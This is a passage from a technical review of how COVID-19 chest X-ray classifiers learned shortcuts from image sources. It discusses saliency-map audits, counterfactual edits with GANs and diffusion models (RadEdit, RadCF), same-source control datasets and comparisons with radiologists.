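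To find out what PubMedCLIP had put into its representations, the researchers used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a network treats two images as similar. Ordinary LRP starts with a score and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP starts with the similarity of two images, *x* and *x′*, which is the sum of the products of their representations Φ:

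y = Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(x′)

Suppose the representations have only two numbers, one for printed text and one for hazy lungs. If the first X-ray has the values 3 and 1, and the second has 3 and 2, their similarity is 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11. Text contributes 9 of the 11. BiLRP traces each number back to the pixels of its own image with LRP, then multiplies the contributions from the two images:

BiLRP(y) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

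The symbol ⊗ pairs every pixel in one image with every pixel in the other. Two images of 224 × 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs, so the researchers group the pixels into patches and draw lines between the patches that contributed most. In the example, the thickest line would connect the text in one X-ray to the text in the other.

In the two pairs of COVID-19 images that Kauffmann and colleagues show, PubMedCLIP treated the paired images as similar because both contained text-like annotations. They found this reliance on text using BiLRP, without needing to know where any image came from. They conclude that it explains the 40% false positive rate, since infected and uninfected patients in the repository may have similar annotations.

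The explanation is plausible but has two gaps. BiLRP explains only PubMedCLIP's representation, and the classifier trained on top of it could in principle give little weight to the text. The repository's negative images are also harder to classify than the NIH ones because they include patients with other infections, such as SARS, so some of the false alarms may come from the classifier confusing similar-looking kinds of pneumonia.

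These figures come from the August 2024 preprint. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work.

### Can a map reveal a wrong diagnosis?

Developers often suggest that a doctor could check a saliency map beside each diagnosis and reject the diagnosis if the map looks wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested this idea in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), using 12 chest findings that included pneumonia but not COVID-19. They trained two networks on NIH images: a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They then examined 303,768 decisions by each network on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

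The first test was whether the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. On 520 findings from Stanford, it did so 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, chose one inside the area 88.8% of the time. The rate varied widely between findings. For the DenseNet-121, it was 96.4% for an enlarged heart in X-rays from the NIH but 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining in X-rays from Hanoi.

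A miss doesn't necessarily mean that the map was wrong. If a network detects a collapsed lung by the chest drain, an accurate map will mark the drain and miss the collapsed part. The hit rate therefore measures whether a map agrees with radiologists, not whether it correctly describes the network. Chapagai and colleagues have some evidence that Grad-CAM maps do correctly describe the network. When they replaced the trained weights in the last part of each network with random ones, the maps changed almost completely, so the maps do depend on what a network has learned.

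The more practical test was whether the maps could be used to identify errors. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false positives, depending on the network and hospital. For each finding, the researchers measured how concentrated the map was on the chest. They divided the share of the map's total brightness inside the chest region by the share of the image that region covers. If the chest region covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the brightness, the score is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image would score 1.

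They then calculated an AUC for separating correct reports from false ones, and compared the maps with the network's confidence, measured by how far its score was from the cut-off. The results for the DenseNet-121 were:

| Hospital | AUC, concentration of map on chest | AUC, network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence was only a modest guide to whether a report was right, but the saliency maps were a worse guide at all three sites and useless at two. Combining the two didn't help. Adding the maps to an error detector set up on NIH data never raised the AUC by more than 0.011, even at the upper end of the margin of error, and in Hanoi it lowered the AUC by 0.023 for the DenseNet-121. Reports with chest-centred maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at the NIH but more likely to be right in Hanoi, so the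 rule the detector took from the NIH data was wrong there.

The maps failed because the image features that lead a network to report, with high confidence, a disease that isn't there are usually in the chest, just as they are when the report is correct. The typical DenseNet-121 map scored about 1.6 whether the report was right or wrong.

This result applies to COVID-19 classifiers only by analogy, and the researchers didn't test how radiologists would use the maps. Their measure also can't distinguish a map that marks the diseased part of a lung from one that marks a healthy part. Still, many COVID-19 studies offered roughly the same reassurance, that the map was in the right area. In this much larger test, a map's being in the right area only very weakly indicated whether the diagnosis was correct.

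### Auditing a network

Saliency maps are more useful for studying a network's behaviour across many images than on a single one. Individual maps may be inaccurate, but if they mark the same corner in hundreds of COVID-19 images and in few of the others, random errors are an unlikely explanation. Selvaraju and colleagues proposed Grad-CAM partly to find this kind of bias in datasets. They also report that untrained people could use the maps to tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both gave the same answers.

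Chapagai and colleagues found that saliency maps provide some information when compared between whole hospitals. For five of the six findings they could compare, the DenseNet-121's maps were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at the NIH, a change that someone monitoring the network could notice. But the transformer's maps changed in both directions, so a shift shows that something is different but not that the network has become less reliable.

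Someone who checks many saliency maps can still miss a shortcut that covers the whole image, such as fine texture, because the maps may highlight the lungs in every image.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 simple classifiers, called probes, at successive depths of MedCLIP, another network trained on medical images and text, and measured how confident each probe was. Earlier work with artificial shortcuts had found that uniform noise affects the early layers and small objects affect the later ones. For collapsed lungs in NIH images, confidence rose in the late layers, as expected if the network used chest drains. For collapsed lungs in PadChest images, it rose in the early layers, which could reflect differences between X-ray machines. The PadChest result is weak because machines from one of the two manufacturers supplied only four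 positive test images, and the images from those machines also had an "R" marker in the corner.

Researchers can test any suspected shortcut by changing the feature involved. Pahde and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, used explanation methods to find artefacts in four medical datasets, then reduced the networks' reliance on them and made the networks more robust. Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to show that CLIP, the general-purpose network behind PubMedCLIP, matched some photographs of garbage trucks by a printed logo. When they added a logo to every truck image, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. When they removed the feature maps that responded most to text, accuracy returned to 85.0%. They report no such repair for PubMedCLIP, so the effect of text in the COVID-19 images remains an inference from the saliency maps.

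## Does the answer change when only the disease is edited out?

A saliency map may suggest that a classifier relied on a letter in the corner of an X-ray, but researchers have to change the letter to find out whether it affected the answer. Several groups have run such tests with counterfactual images, which are generated versions of real X-rays with chosen features changed. For COVID-19 classifiers, the most informative edit removes the signs of disease and leaves everything else unchanged. If the classifier still labels the image "COVID-19", something else in the image was enough to produce that answer.

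Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray with pneumonia in the left lung a score of 0.95, and the saliency map is red over that lung. The red could mark the pneumonia or the fine texture that the hospital's machine leaves on every image. A researcher then replaces the pneumonia with healthy-looking lung of the same texture. If the score falls to 0.10, the classifier depended on the pneumonia, but if it stays at 0.94, the classifier can give a high score without it.

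A masking test is a cruder version of the same experiment because covering part of the image with a black box can itself lower the classifier's score, whereas a well-edited image still looks like an ordinary X-ray.

### Turning a negative X-ray into a positive one

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee altered X-rays with generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more convincing images.

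The original GANs made images from random noise. Altering an existing X-ray is harder, because many methods learn from matched pairs, and nobody has pairs of X-rays that differ only in whether the patient has COVID-19. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, describe a design called CycleGAN that needs only a pile of negative images and a pile of positive ones. It has two generators, *G* for turning negatives into positives and *F* for the reverse. Training on a negative X-ray *x* goes as follows:

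1. *G* alters *x*, and a discriminator judges whether the result, G(x), looks like a real positive.
2. *F* turns G(x) back into a negative, F(G(x)).
3. The training algorithm compares F(G(x)) with *x* pixel by pixel and penalises any difference.

The same happens in the opposite direction for a positive X-ray *y*. The penalty, averaged over the images, is

L = |F(G(x)) − x| + |G(F(y)) − y|

Without this penalty, *G* could ignore its input and produce the same convincing positive X-ray every time. *F* could not reconstruct the original X-ray from that image, so the penalty pushes *G* to keep the ribs, the heart and anything else that doesn't distinguish the two sets of X-rays.

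DeGrave and colleagues altered negative X-rays to look positive and positive ones to look negative, then gave the altered images to the classifiers they were auditing. DeGrave told Physics World that this "would typically fool those networks" into giving the opposite answer. The Allen School names text markers and the patient's position among the features behind the classifiers' answers, based on the altered images and the saliency maps.

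The researchers also edited some images by hand, swapping the printed text between a positive X-ray and a negative one. According to Physics World, this again showed that the classifiers' performance depended on the text. The result is easier to interpret than that of the GAN experiment because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed.

### The difference between two datasets

DeGrave concluded that the classifiers "looked at" the features the generators changed. The experiment supports this for at least one of the changes in a typical image, but not for all of them. A generator trained on two sets of X-rays learns whatever distinguishes the sets, and a particular classifier may use only some of those differences.

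For example, suppose the positive images have a white letter in the corner, pale patches in the lungs and strong contrast, and the negative images have none of these. The generator has to add all three to a negative X-ray for it to pass the discriminator as positive. If one classifier responds only to the letter and another only to the patches, the altered image changes both classifiers' answers, and the added contrast affects neither. Adding just the letter by hand would change only the first classifier's answer, which is why the text swap is a useful addition to the generated images.

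Mertes and colleagues make the same objection to using a plain CycleGAN as an explanation, because its generators learn from the two classes of images without reference to the classifier's decisions. They therefore added a term to the training objective that accounts for those decisions. Kumar (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, also trained two generators under a classifier's supervision, requiring each altered image to resemble the original but receive the opposite label. Subtracting one image from the other gives a map of what changed.

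With this supervision, the altered images depend on the classifier, but they still depend on the generator. A generator that is good at drawing letters and bad at drawing pneumonia may add a letter even when pneumonia would have had a larger effect on the classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as explaining one black box with another.

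Kelly and colleagues propose an alternative that uses no generator. For an image classified as healthy, their program finds a similar image classified as diseased, along with a minimal set of pixels sufficient for that classification. It then shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy image towards the brightness values in that set, enlarging the rectangle if necessary, until the classification changes. The result may not look like disease, which Kelly and colleagues consider acceptable because the purpose is to find out what the classifier identifies as disease. They tested the method on brain scans and photographs of skin, not on chest X-rays.

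### How RadEdit removes the disease

A direct test of a COVID-19 classifier requires an edit that removes the disease without touching the signs of where the image came from. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, developed a way to do this with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. During training, the developers mix each image with random noise, and the network learns to estimate the noise so that it can take it out again. At step *t*, the noisy image is

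xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the original image, ε is the noise, and *aₜ* falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, when almost nothing of the image is left. For instance, when *aₜ* is 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise.

Pérez-García and colleagues trained their diffusion model on 487,680 X-rays from the NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, together with parts of the radiologists' reports or lists of the conditions present. The model could therefore generate an X-ray to match a short text, called a prompt. The researchers then edited X-rays of COVID-19 patients from BIMCV, the Valencian image bank, in these steps:

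1. They added noise to the X-ray step by step and recorded the information needed to retrace each step. Without any further changes, retracing the steps would give back the original.
2. They marked where the disease was. BIMCV supplies boxes drawn around the signs of COVID-19, and these boxes became the "edit mask".
3. They gave the model the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a common description of a normal chest X-ray, and let it remove the noise again. The prompt affected only the area inside the boxes.
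4. They made everything outside the boxes the "keep mask". After each step, the program undid any change in that area.
5. They discarded poor edits with an automatic filter.

The prompt's effect has to be strong enough to remove the disease completely. At every step, the model estimates the noise with and without the prompt, and the program multiplies the difference by 15. If the estimate for one point is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.22 with it, the program uses 0.20 + 15 × 0.02 = 0.50.

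The filter uses a separate network that turns images and text into lists of numbers. It compares the change from the original X-ray to the edited one with the change from the word "Opacities" to the prompt. The score is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers dropped every edit that scored below 0.2, which left 2,774 images.

The keep mask matters because a diffusion model also learns which features go together. When the researchers edited a BIMCV image with LANCE, an earlier method that relies on the prompt alone, the edit removed the laterality marker along with the disease and changed the field of view. A classifier that relied on the marker would change its answer after such an edit, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that it had been responding to the disease.

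The same problem arose with collapsed lungs, where LANCE removed the chest drain along with the collapse. RadEdit used one mask for the collapsed area and another for the drain, and produced more than 600 X-rays with a drain but no collapsed lung. The real test set contained only 16 such X-rays. A classifier trained on data in which drains and collapsed lungs usually occurred together correctly classified 93.3% of the real test images and 17.9% of the edited ones.

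### From 99.1% to 5.5%

Pérez-García and colleagues followed the design of DeGrave and colleagues and trained two kinds of COVID-19 classifier. The first, which I call the two-source classifier, would have been typical in 2020. Its COVID-19 images came from Valencia and its negative images from MIMIC-CXR, an archive from a Boston hospital.

The second, the same-source classifier, used the same COVID-19 images, but its negative images also came from BIMCV. Both classifiers were ResNet50 networks. The researchers trained each five times and averaged the results.

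| Classifier | Accuracy, real test images | Accuracy, edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Two-source | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| Same-source | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The real test images were 384 from Valencian COVID-19 patients and 500 from Boston. The edited images had all lost their marked signs of disease, so the correct label for each was negative. The two-source classifier labeled only 5.5% of them negative. Something outside the marked areas, or some trace left inside them, was enough for it to label the rest positive.

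"COVID-19" was the wrong answer for an X-ray without visible pneumonia, even though the patient was still infected, because the labels for the Valencian images described how the X-ray looked. An image counted as positive if its appearance was typical of COVID-19 or indeterminate, and as negative if it showed no pneumonia or had an atypical appearance.

The result doesn't identify the shortcut. Pérez-García and colleagues point to laterality markers and the field of view, which visibly differ between the two collections, but the edits also left contrast and other signs of an image's source in place. To find out which sign matters, researchers would have to keep the disease and change one sign at a time. Müller and colleagues made this kind of edit when they painted over letters and markers.

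### Could the editing itself have caused the failure?

Edited images may contain faint seams or smudges that a classifier could mistake for disease. If the edits had left marks that look like COVID-19, the same-source classifier should also have labelled most of the edited images positive. Instead, it labelled 76.0% of them negative, and its accuracy was about the same as on real images.

The comparison can't rule out a mark that affects only the two-source classifier, since the two networks learned different features. But the most likely side effect of the editing would have pushed that classifier towards the correct label, negative. The diffusion model was trained on MIMIC-CXR and two other American archives, not on BIMCV, and Pérez-García and colleagues suggest that editing unfamiliar images makes them look more like the model's training images. The edited X-rays would then have looked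 slightly more like the Boston ones, which the two-source classifier had learned to label negative, but it still labelled the edited X-rays positive.

The 76.0% is weaker evidence that the same-source classifier detects COVID-19. Every edited image is negative, so a network that called everything negative would score 100%. The 74.4% on the real test images doesn't resolve this, because it combines results on positive and negative images. If all 384 Valencian images counted as positive, the classifier could have reached 74.4% by getting every Boston image right and finding only 41% of the COVID-19 cases, or by finding every case and getting 55% of the Boston images right. In the first scenario, it would have called 59% of the COVID-19 images negative before any editing, so removing the disease would have made only a modest difference. The share of images whose predicted label changed after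 the edit would have been more informative than either accuracy.

The same-source classifier's result also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points on the edited images. The two-source classifier's standard deviation was 2.1 points, far too small to affect the conclusion.

The result may also partly reflect memorisation. The test set had only 384 Valencian COVID-19 images, so unless the researchers edited some of them several times, at least 2,390 of the 2,774 edited images were versions of X-rays used to train the classifiers or to choose the best version of each. A network might recognise the ribs and shoulders of a patient it had already learned to label positive. The same-source classifier had trained on the same COVID-19 images and still classified most of the edited ones as negative, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole result.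 Reporting the accuracy separately for edited test images would show how much it contributed.

### Disease outside the boxes

The boxes may not contain all the disease. COVID-19 pneumonia often appears as a faint haze with no clear edge, and the keep mask would have preserved any haze outside the boxes. Some of the two-source classifier's positive results on the edited images could therefore have been correct.

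Leftover disease could explain the result only if it were present in nearly all the images and the same-source classifier missed it in about three quarters of them. That is possible, because the same-source classifier's published accuracies don't rule out that it is insensitive to mild disease. But a shortcut is more plausible, because the two-source classifier labeled 99.1% of the real images correctly, a far higher rate than radiologists achieve.

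The filter is little help here because it checks whether the image changed in roughly the right direction, and an edit can pass even if some disease remains. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that the filter's network may be biased, and that a drop in a classifier's performance may partly reflect poor edits. Human readers would be a better check. *RoentMod*, a study of a similar editing model, used a reader study to remove generated X-rays that looked unrealistic or contained an unintended condition.

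*RoentMod* also ran the reverse test, adding disease to normal X-rays and measuring how far each classifier's score rose. Because a score of 0.3 might be unusually high for one classifier and ordinary for another, the researchers converted each score to a percentile among that classifier's predictions.

The two-source classifier didn't need the disease to label a Valencian image positive, but it might still have responded to disease when the signs of an image's source were weaker or absent. Researchers could test this by adding COVID-19 pneumonia to the Boston X-rays. If the classifier still called them negative, that would be much better evidence that it ignored the disease.

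RadEdit also provides evidence that disease can make the lung outlines used in some masking tests less accurate. Pérez-García and colleagues added consolidation to healthy X-rays and measured how well two segmentation networks traced the lungs. The Dice score, which is the F1 score applied to pixels, fell from 97.4 to 85.9 for a network trained mostly on healthy people, and from 95.5 to 88.1 for one trained on a larger set with many abnormalities. The first network often left the diseased area out of its outline.

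### Changing the view without a mask

RadEdit needs a mask marking the disease, which few datasets include. Masks also don't suit features that affect the whole image, such as the patient's age or the X-ray's projection, both of which can act as shortcuts. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) introduced RadCF, which replaces masks and prompts with a short list of facts about each X-ray: the projection, the patient's age and sex, and whether there is fluid around the lungs.

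RadCF treats an X-ray *x* as the product of these facts, *p*, and a set of numbers, *u*, that stands for everything else about the image:

x = f(u, p)

To make a counterfactual image, the program works backwards from the X-ray and its recorded facts to find *u*. It then changes one fact, such as the projection from front-to-back to back-to-front, and runs *f* with the same *u*. The new image should show the same patient from the other direction. Xing and colleagues trained the model on CheXpert and adapted it to NIH images.

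They then used it to look for a shortcut they had created on purpose. Their classifiers detected fluid around the lungs, not COVID-19. The researchers selected NIH images to make ten training sets in which the projection predicted the fluid more and more strongly. In the most balanced set, 9.9% of the front-to-back images and 17.9% of the back-to-front images showed fluid. In the most biased set, the rates were 0.6% and 81.0%.

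The researchers trained classifiers on each set, switched the projection of every test X-ray and counted how often the answer changed. The rate rose from 11% for the most balanced set to 47% for the most biased. Over the same range, the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it was a much weaker sign of the problem. As a control, they also flipped the test images, moved them slightly and altered their colours. These edits changed answers at a steady rate across the sets, so the biased classifiers had not just become more sensitive to any alteration.

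According to a separate network, RadCF changed the projection in more than 99% of images but preserved the fluid status in only 73%. Some answers may therefore have changed because RadCF accidentally added or removed fluid. This could explain why 11% of answers changed even with the most balanced training set. It is less likely to explain the steady rise, because the researchers varied the bias in the classifiers' training data.

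Removing disease without a mask was harder than changing the projection. When the researchers used RadCF to add or remove fluid, six independent classifiers detected the intended change in only 32% to 47% of images. Results from testing COVID-19 classifiers on such edits would be hard to interpret, because a classifier whose prediction stayed the same might be responding to disease that was still in the image.

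RadCF also needs training data in which the features vary separately. With complete source confounding, every image of the disease also carries the signs of its source, so a generator cannot learn from them which changes belong to the disease and which to the source. RadEdit avoided this problem in the COVID-19 experiment because the boxes showed where the disease was.

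## What happens when both groups of patients come from the same source?

In same-source data, infected and uninfected patients come from the same hospital or hospital system, so a classifier can't tell them apart by recognising which collection an image came from. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different group from Zhang, Griner and colleagues, used such data as a control in *How intra-source imbalanced datasets impact the performance of deep learning*. They trained the same network on a dataset with source confounding and on one without it, and hid the lungs in both.

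### One network, two datasets

The confounded dataset, Qata-COV19, had 3,761 positive images from five sources and 3,761 negative images from seven different sources. The positive images came from BIMCV, Hannover, Cohen's repository and two other collections. The negative images included the RSNA set, PadChest and the Kaggle X-rays of small children. The other dataset had 2,461 positive and 2,461 negative images, all from BIMCV.

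Zhang and colleagues used VGG-16, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and hid the lungs using the masking protocol and U-Net of Sadre and colleagues. They trained a separate network on each version of the images and measured the AUC with five-fold cross-validation.

| Dataset | AUC, whole image | AUC, lungs boxed out |
|---|---|---|
| Qata-COV19 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| BIMCV | 0.734 | 0.525 |

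Hiding the lungs made no difference on Qata-COV19. On BIMCV, it left the network with a result of 0.525, plus or minus 0.075, which is indistinguishable from guessing. With the best possible cut-off, the BIMCV networks were right 68% of the time on whole images and 55% with the lungs hidden. The 55% is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the scores, which usually puts even a network that guesses a little over 50%.

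The earlier masking tests lacked this comparison. Sadre and colleagues' networks found most COVID-19 cases with the lungs boxed out, perhaps because of diseased tissue or medical clues outside the boxes. But those explanations should apply to BIMCV too. The BIMCV and Qata-COV19 tests used the same U-Net, the same type of network and many of the same infected patients. If the area outside the boxes revealed COVID-19, the BIMCV network should have done clearly better than chance. The near-perfect score on Qata-COV19 must therefore have come mostly from differences between the collections.

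The datasets also differ in difficulty. In Qata-COV19, COVID-19 patients are compared with small children and many healthy adults, while the uninfected BIMCV patients were tested for suspected COVID-19 and some had other kinds of pneumonia. This difference may explain part of the gap between 0.998 and 0.734 on whole images. It could explain a score of 0.998 without the lungs only through clues such as the children's small shoulders, which are a form of source confounding.

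In *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning*, Pedrosa, Aresta and colleagues (2022) used much the same infected patients but different negatives. They took COVID-19 images from BIMCV and negative images from PadChest, which is also from the Valencian region. Their ResNet-18 had an AUC of about 0.98, close to the 0.96 that Ben Ahmed and colleagues got from the same two collections. Zhang and colleagues, whose negative images also came from BIMCV, got 0.73. Taking both groups from the same region was evidently not enough to remove the shortcut.

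### Swapping the test sets

Zhang and colleagues then tested each network on whole images from the other dataset. The Qata-COV19 network had an AUC of 0.50 on BIMCV, and the BIMCV network had an AUC of 0.84 on Qata-COV19. (One paragraph of their results swaps the names of the two networks, but the figure captions and the discussion match the version given here.) In an earlier run with a single split into training and test images, the Qata-COV19 network labelled every BIMCV image positive, including those from uninfected patients.

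Unfamiliar X-ray machines don't explain the poor results here. BIMCV had supplied some of the positive images in Qata-COV19, so the network had already trained on Valencian X-rays, probably including those of many infected patients in the test. But it had never seen a negative image from BIMCV, and it treated the look of BIMCV images as a sign of COVID-19.

The overlap makes the 0.84 less impressive. If all 2,461 positive BIMCV images are also in Qata-COV19, they make up 65% of its positives, and the BIMCV network had trained on most of them. Suppose it ranked these images above the negatives in 95% of pairings. It could then reach 0.84 overall by ranking the other positives above the negatives in only about 63% of pairings. The negatives in Qata-COV19 were also easier to classify than those in BIMCV, which could explain why the network did better on Qata-COV19 than on BIMCV. A test restricted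 to positive images from Hannover and the other non-Valencian sources would have been more convincing.

*Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* reports more modest results for four networks trained on BIMCV images, which were labelled using a laboratory test from the same day. The networks were mediocre on both BIMCV and COVIDx, but their accuracy did not collapse on COVIDx, which they weren't trained on. The published figures imply accuracies between 65% and 72% on other BIMCV images, and between 59% and 72% on COVIDx, where guessing would give 50%.

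The same researchers also trained networks to separate COVIDx positives from BIMCV negatives, then swapped the sources and tested them on BIMCV positives and COVIDx negatives. The networks identified only 4% to 8% of the infected patients. With the training and test sets reversed, they identified 42% to 80%, but the published precision implies that they also labelled well over 90% of the uninfected BIMCV patients positive. A network that had learned even a little about the disease, and nothing about the source, would have done better than chance in both tests.

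### The marker in the LIME maps

To see which parts of an image the networks used, Zhang and colleagues made LIME maps for two BIMCV images, one positive and one negative, and highlighted the five patches that contributed most. For the network trained on Qata-COV19, which classified both images as positive, these patches included the marker printed on BIMCV images and other areas outside the lungs. The network trained on BIMCV relied more on patches inside the lungs and classified both images correctly.

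The maps fit the test results, since a network that treats the BIMCV marker as a sign of COVID-19 would call every BIMCV patient infected. But two images can't show how often the marker changed the network's answer. To measure that, the researchers could have erased it from all the negative images and counted how many labels changed. The marker is probably not the whole explanation, because the COVIDx networks in the other study kept their high internal scores when everything outside the lungs was blacked out.

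The evidence about the BIMCV network also conflicts. In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis*, saliency maps of BIMCV-trained networks often highlighted areas outside the lungs, and the maps differed greatly between networks with similar scores. Yet networks retrained on the lungs alone still found 56% to 71% of the infected patients, compared with 59% to 71% before. The score of Zhang and colleagues' network fell to 0.525 without the lungs, which is much better evidence that it needed the chest than the two maps are.

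### Two hospitals in Lombardy

An AUC of 0.73 is poor compared with the claims of 2020, and other researchers who took both groups of patients from one region also reported fairly modest results. In *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, Castiglioni, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained ten ResNet-50 networks on 250 infected and 250 uninfected patients from two hospitals near Milan. The networks' averaged outputs had an AUC of 0.89 in cross-validation.

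The data from one hospital, San Donato, still contained obvious shortcuts. Its 115 infected patients came in February and March 2020, while its 115 uninfected patients came in the same weeks of 2019 and had no lung abnormalities in their reports. The projection of the images also differed, with 87 of the infected patients having a front-to-back image taken at the bedside, compared with 16 of the uninfected. A classifier that used only projection would have been right about 186 of the 230 patients, or 81%.

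The other hospital, San Gerardo in Monza, provided a fairer test, with 110 consecutive patients with suspected COVID-19 who arrived between 14 and 19 March 2020, after the training patients. All had bedside X-rays, so the networks could not use the year or the projection to tell infected patients from uninfected ones. The AUC was 0.81. The networks correctly classified 59 of 74 infected patients and 29 of 36 uninfected ones. If they had labelled every bedside image positive, they would have misclassified all 36 uninfected patients.

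The drop from 0.89 to 0.81 would be expected if the San Donato shortcuts had raised the first figure, but with only 36 uninfected patients it could also be due to chance. Because the test patients came from a hospital used in training, the result provides little evidence of how well the networks would perform at other hospitals.

Two radiologists, with 15 and 6 years of experience, read the same 110 images without any clinical information. Each identified 47 of the 74 infected patients, and they correctly identified 28 and 31 of the uninfected ones, respectively. The networks therefore did somewhat better at identifying infected patients and about as well at identifying uninfected ones, a believable result for a useful classifier.

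### Radiologists as a yardstick

In Cochrane's *How accurate is chest imaging for diagnosing COVID-19?*, human readers of chest X-rays averaged 73% for both sensitivity and specificity, but individual studies ranged from 44% to 94% for sensitivity and from 24% to 93% for specificity. Roughly half of the studies in the whole review, which also covers other kinds of scan, had a high or unclear risk of bias. Experience also matters. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography in high COVID-19 prevalence setting*, two residents reading together cleared only 57.9% of uninfected patients, while the expert cleared 81.2%.

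Comparisons in which radiologists and software assess the same patients' images are more useful than these averages. *A comparison of Covid-19 early detection between convolutional neural networks and radiologists* (Albiol, Albiol and colleagues, 2022) used patients from BIMCV, so it is the closest benchmark for Zhang and colleagues' result. Five radiologists read images of 225 infected and 255 uninfected patients, all taken at the first hospital visit. The researchers averaged the radiologists' scores and compared them with those of four networks combined.

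*COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared five thoracic radiologists with a commercial program on 172 Korean patients. *COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence* (Baruah, Runge and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison on 60 infected and 60 uninfected American patients. The review *Artificial intelligence for imaging-based COVID-19 detection* includes DeepCOVID-XR, a network for which both figures were unusually high.

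| Comparison | Radiologists' AUC | Software's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Albiol and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Hwang and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Baruah and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| DeepCOVID-XR | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The Korean result is especially informative because the manufacturer had trained the program to detect pneumonia and other abnormalities in general, not COVID-19 specifically, so it couldn't have learned which collections the COVID-19 images came from. Its AUC of 0.71 suggests roughly how well a classifier can identify COVID-19 patients from lung abnormalities alone. Not every infected patient had pneumonia, and when Hwang and colleagues tested instead for pneumonia visible on a CT scan taken within a day, the program's AUC rose to 0.79 and the radiologists' to 0.78. The task was probably easier than it is in practice because the study excluded uninfected patients whose scans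 showed pneumonia.

Zhang and colleagues' 0.73 is almost the same as the radiologists' result on BIMCV images. Albiol and colleagues' 0.85 is harder to interpret. Their networks had more than twice as many training images as Zhang and colleagues', and more varied alterations of those images during training, so they may have learned more about the disease. But BIMCV covers 23 hospitals, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a single facility, and the images came from equipment made by 20 manufacturers. If some hospitals had a much higher share of infected patients than others, a network could score higher by recognising the hospital, as in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia experiments. Albiol and colleagues divided the patients at random rather than holding back whole hospitals, so their test can't rule this out.

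### What can the lungs alone support?

A simple calculation shows why the answer depends on the patients. Suppose a share *v* of infected patients have visible signs on the X-ray, and a share *f* of uninfected patients have signs that look the same. Everyone else looks normal. A classifier that uses only these signs will rank an infected patient with signs above an uninfected patient without them, get the reverse pairing wrong, and be right half the time when both look alike. Its AUC is then

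AUC = (1 + v − f) / 2

In Hwang and colleagues' study, CT scans showed pneumonia in 67 of the 80 infected patients and in none of the uninfected, so *v* is 0.84 and *f* is 0. Even a classifier that detected every case of pneumonia visible on CT would have an AUC of 0.92. Among the walk-in patients around New York, the radiologists called about 42% of the infected patients' X-rays abnormal, which makes *v* 0.42 and limits the AUC to at most 0.71. If a fifth of the uninfected patients also had similar signs, the two AUCs would fall to 0.82 and 0.61.

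These limits aren't strict, since a network may detect more than a radiologist does and some signs are more typical of COVID-19 than others. But for an AUC of 0.998, *v* would have to exceed *f* by 0.996. Nearly every infected patient would need visible signs and almost no uninfected patient could have similar ones, which is far from true of any patient group described here.

In some groups of patients, the lungs show very little about who has COVID-19. *COVID-19 screening in low resource settings using artificial intelligence for chest radiographs* reports on 3,231 people, of whom 168 had a positive laboratory test. A radiologist saw nothing abnormal in 65% of the readable images from infected people and 60% of those from uninfected people. A COVID-19 classifier had an AUC of 0.60. In *A comparison of CXR-CAD software to radiologists in identifying COVID-19*, a study in Malawi and Zambia,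 radiologists identified 73% of the infected patients but also thought about half of the uninfected ones had COVID-19.

Even within one hospital, a classifier's performance can vary by ward. Pedrosa and colleagues collected 6,361 X-rays from a hospital centre in northern Portugal, including every patient with a laboratory test between March and July 2020. A network trained on public data and then on radiologists' readings had an AUC of 0.56 to 0.59 on images from the emergency department, and 0.78 to 0.86 on images from two machines used in inpatient wards and intensive care. Radiologists also missed more infections in the emergency department. The researchers think the emergency patients were at an earlier stage of the disease, when less shows on an X-ray. They conclude that such a network would be more useful for following severe cases than for screening new arrivals.

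### What a single source can still hide

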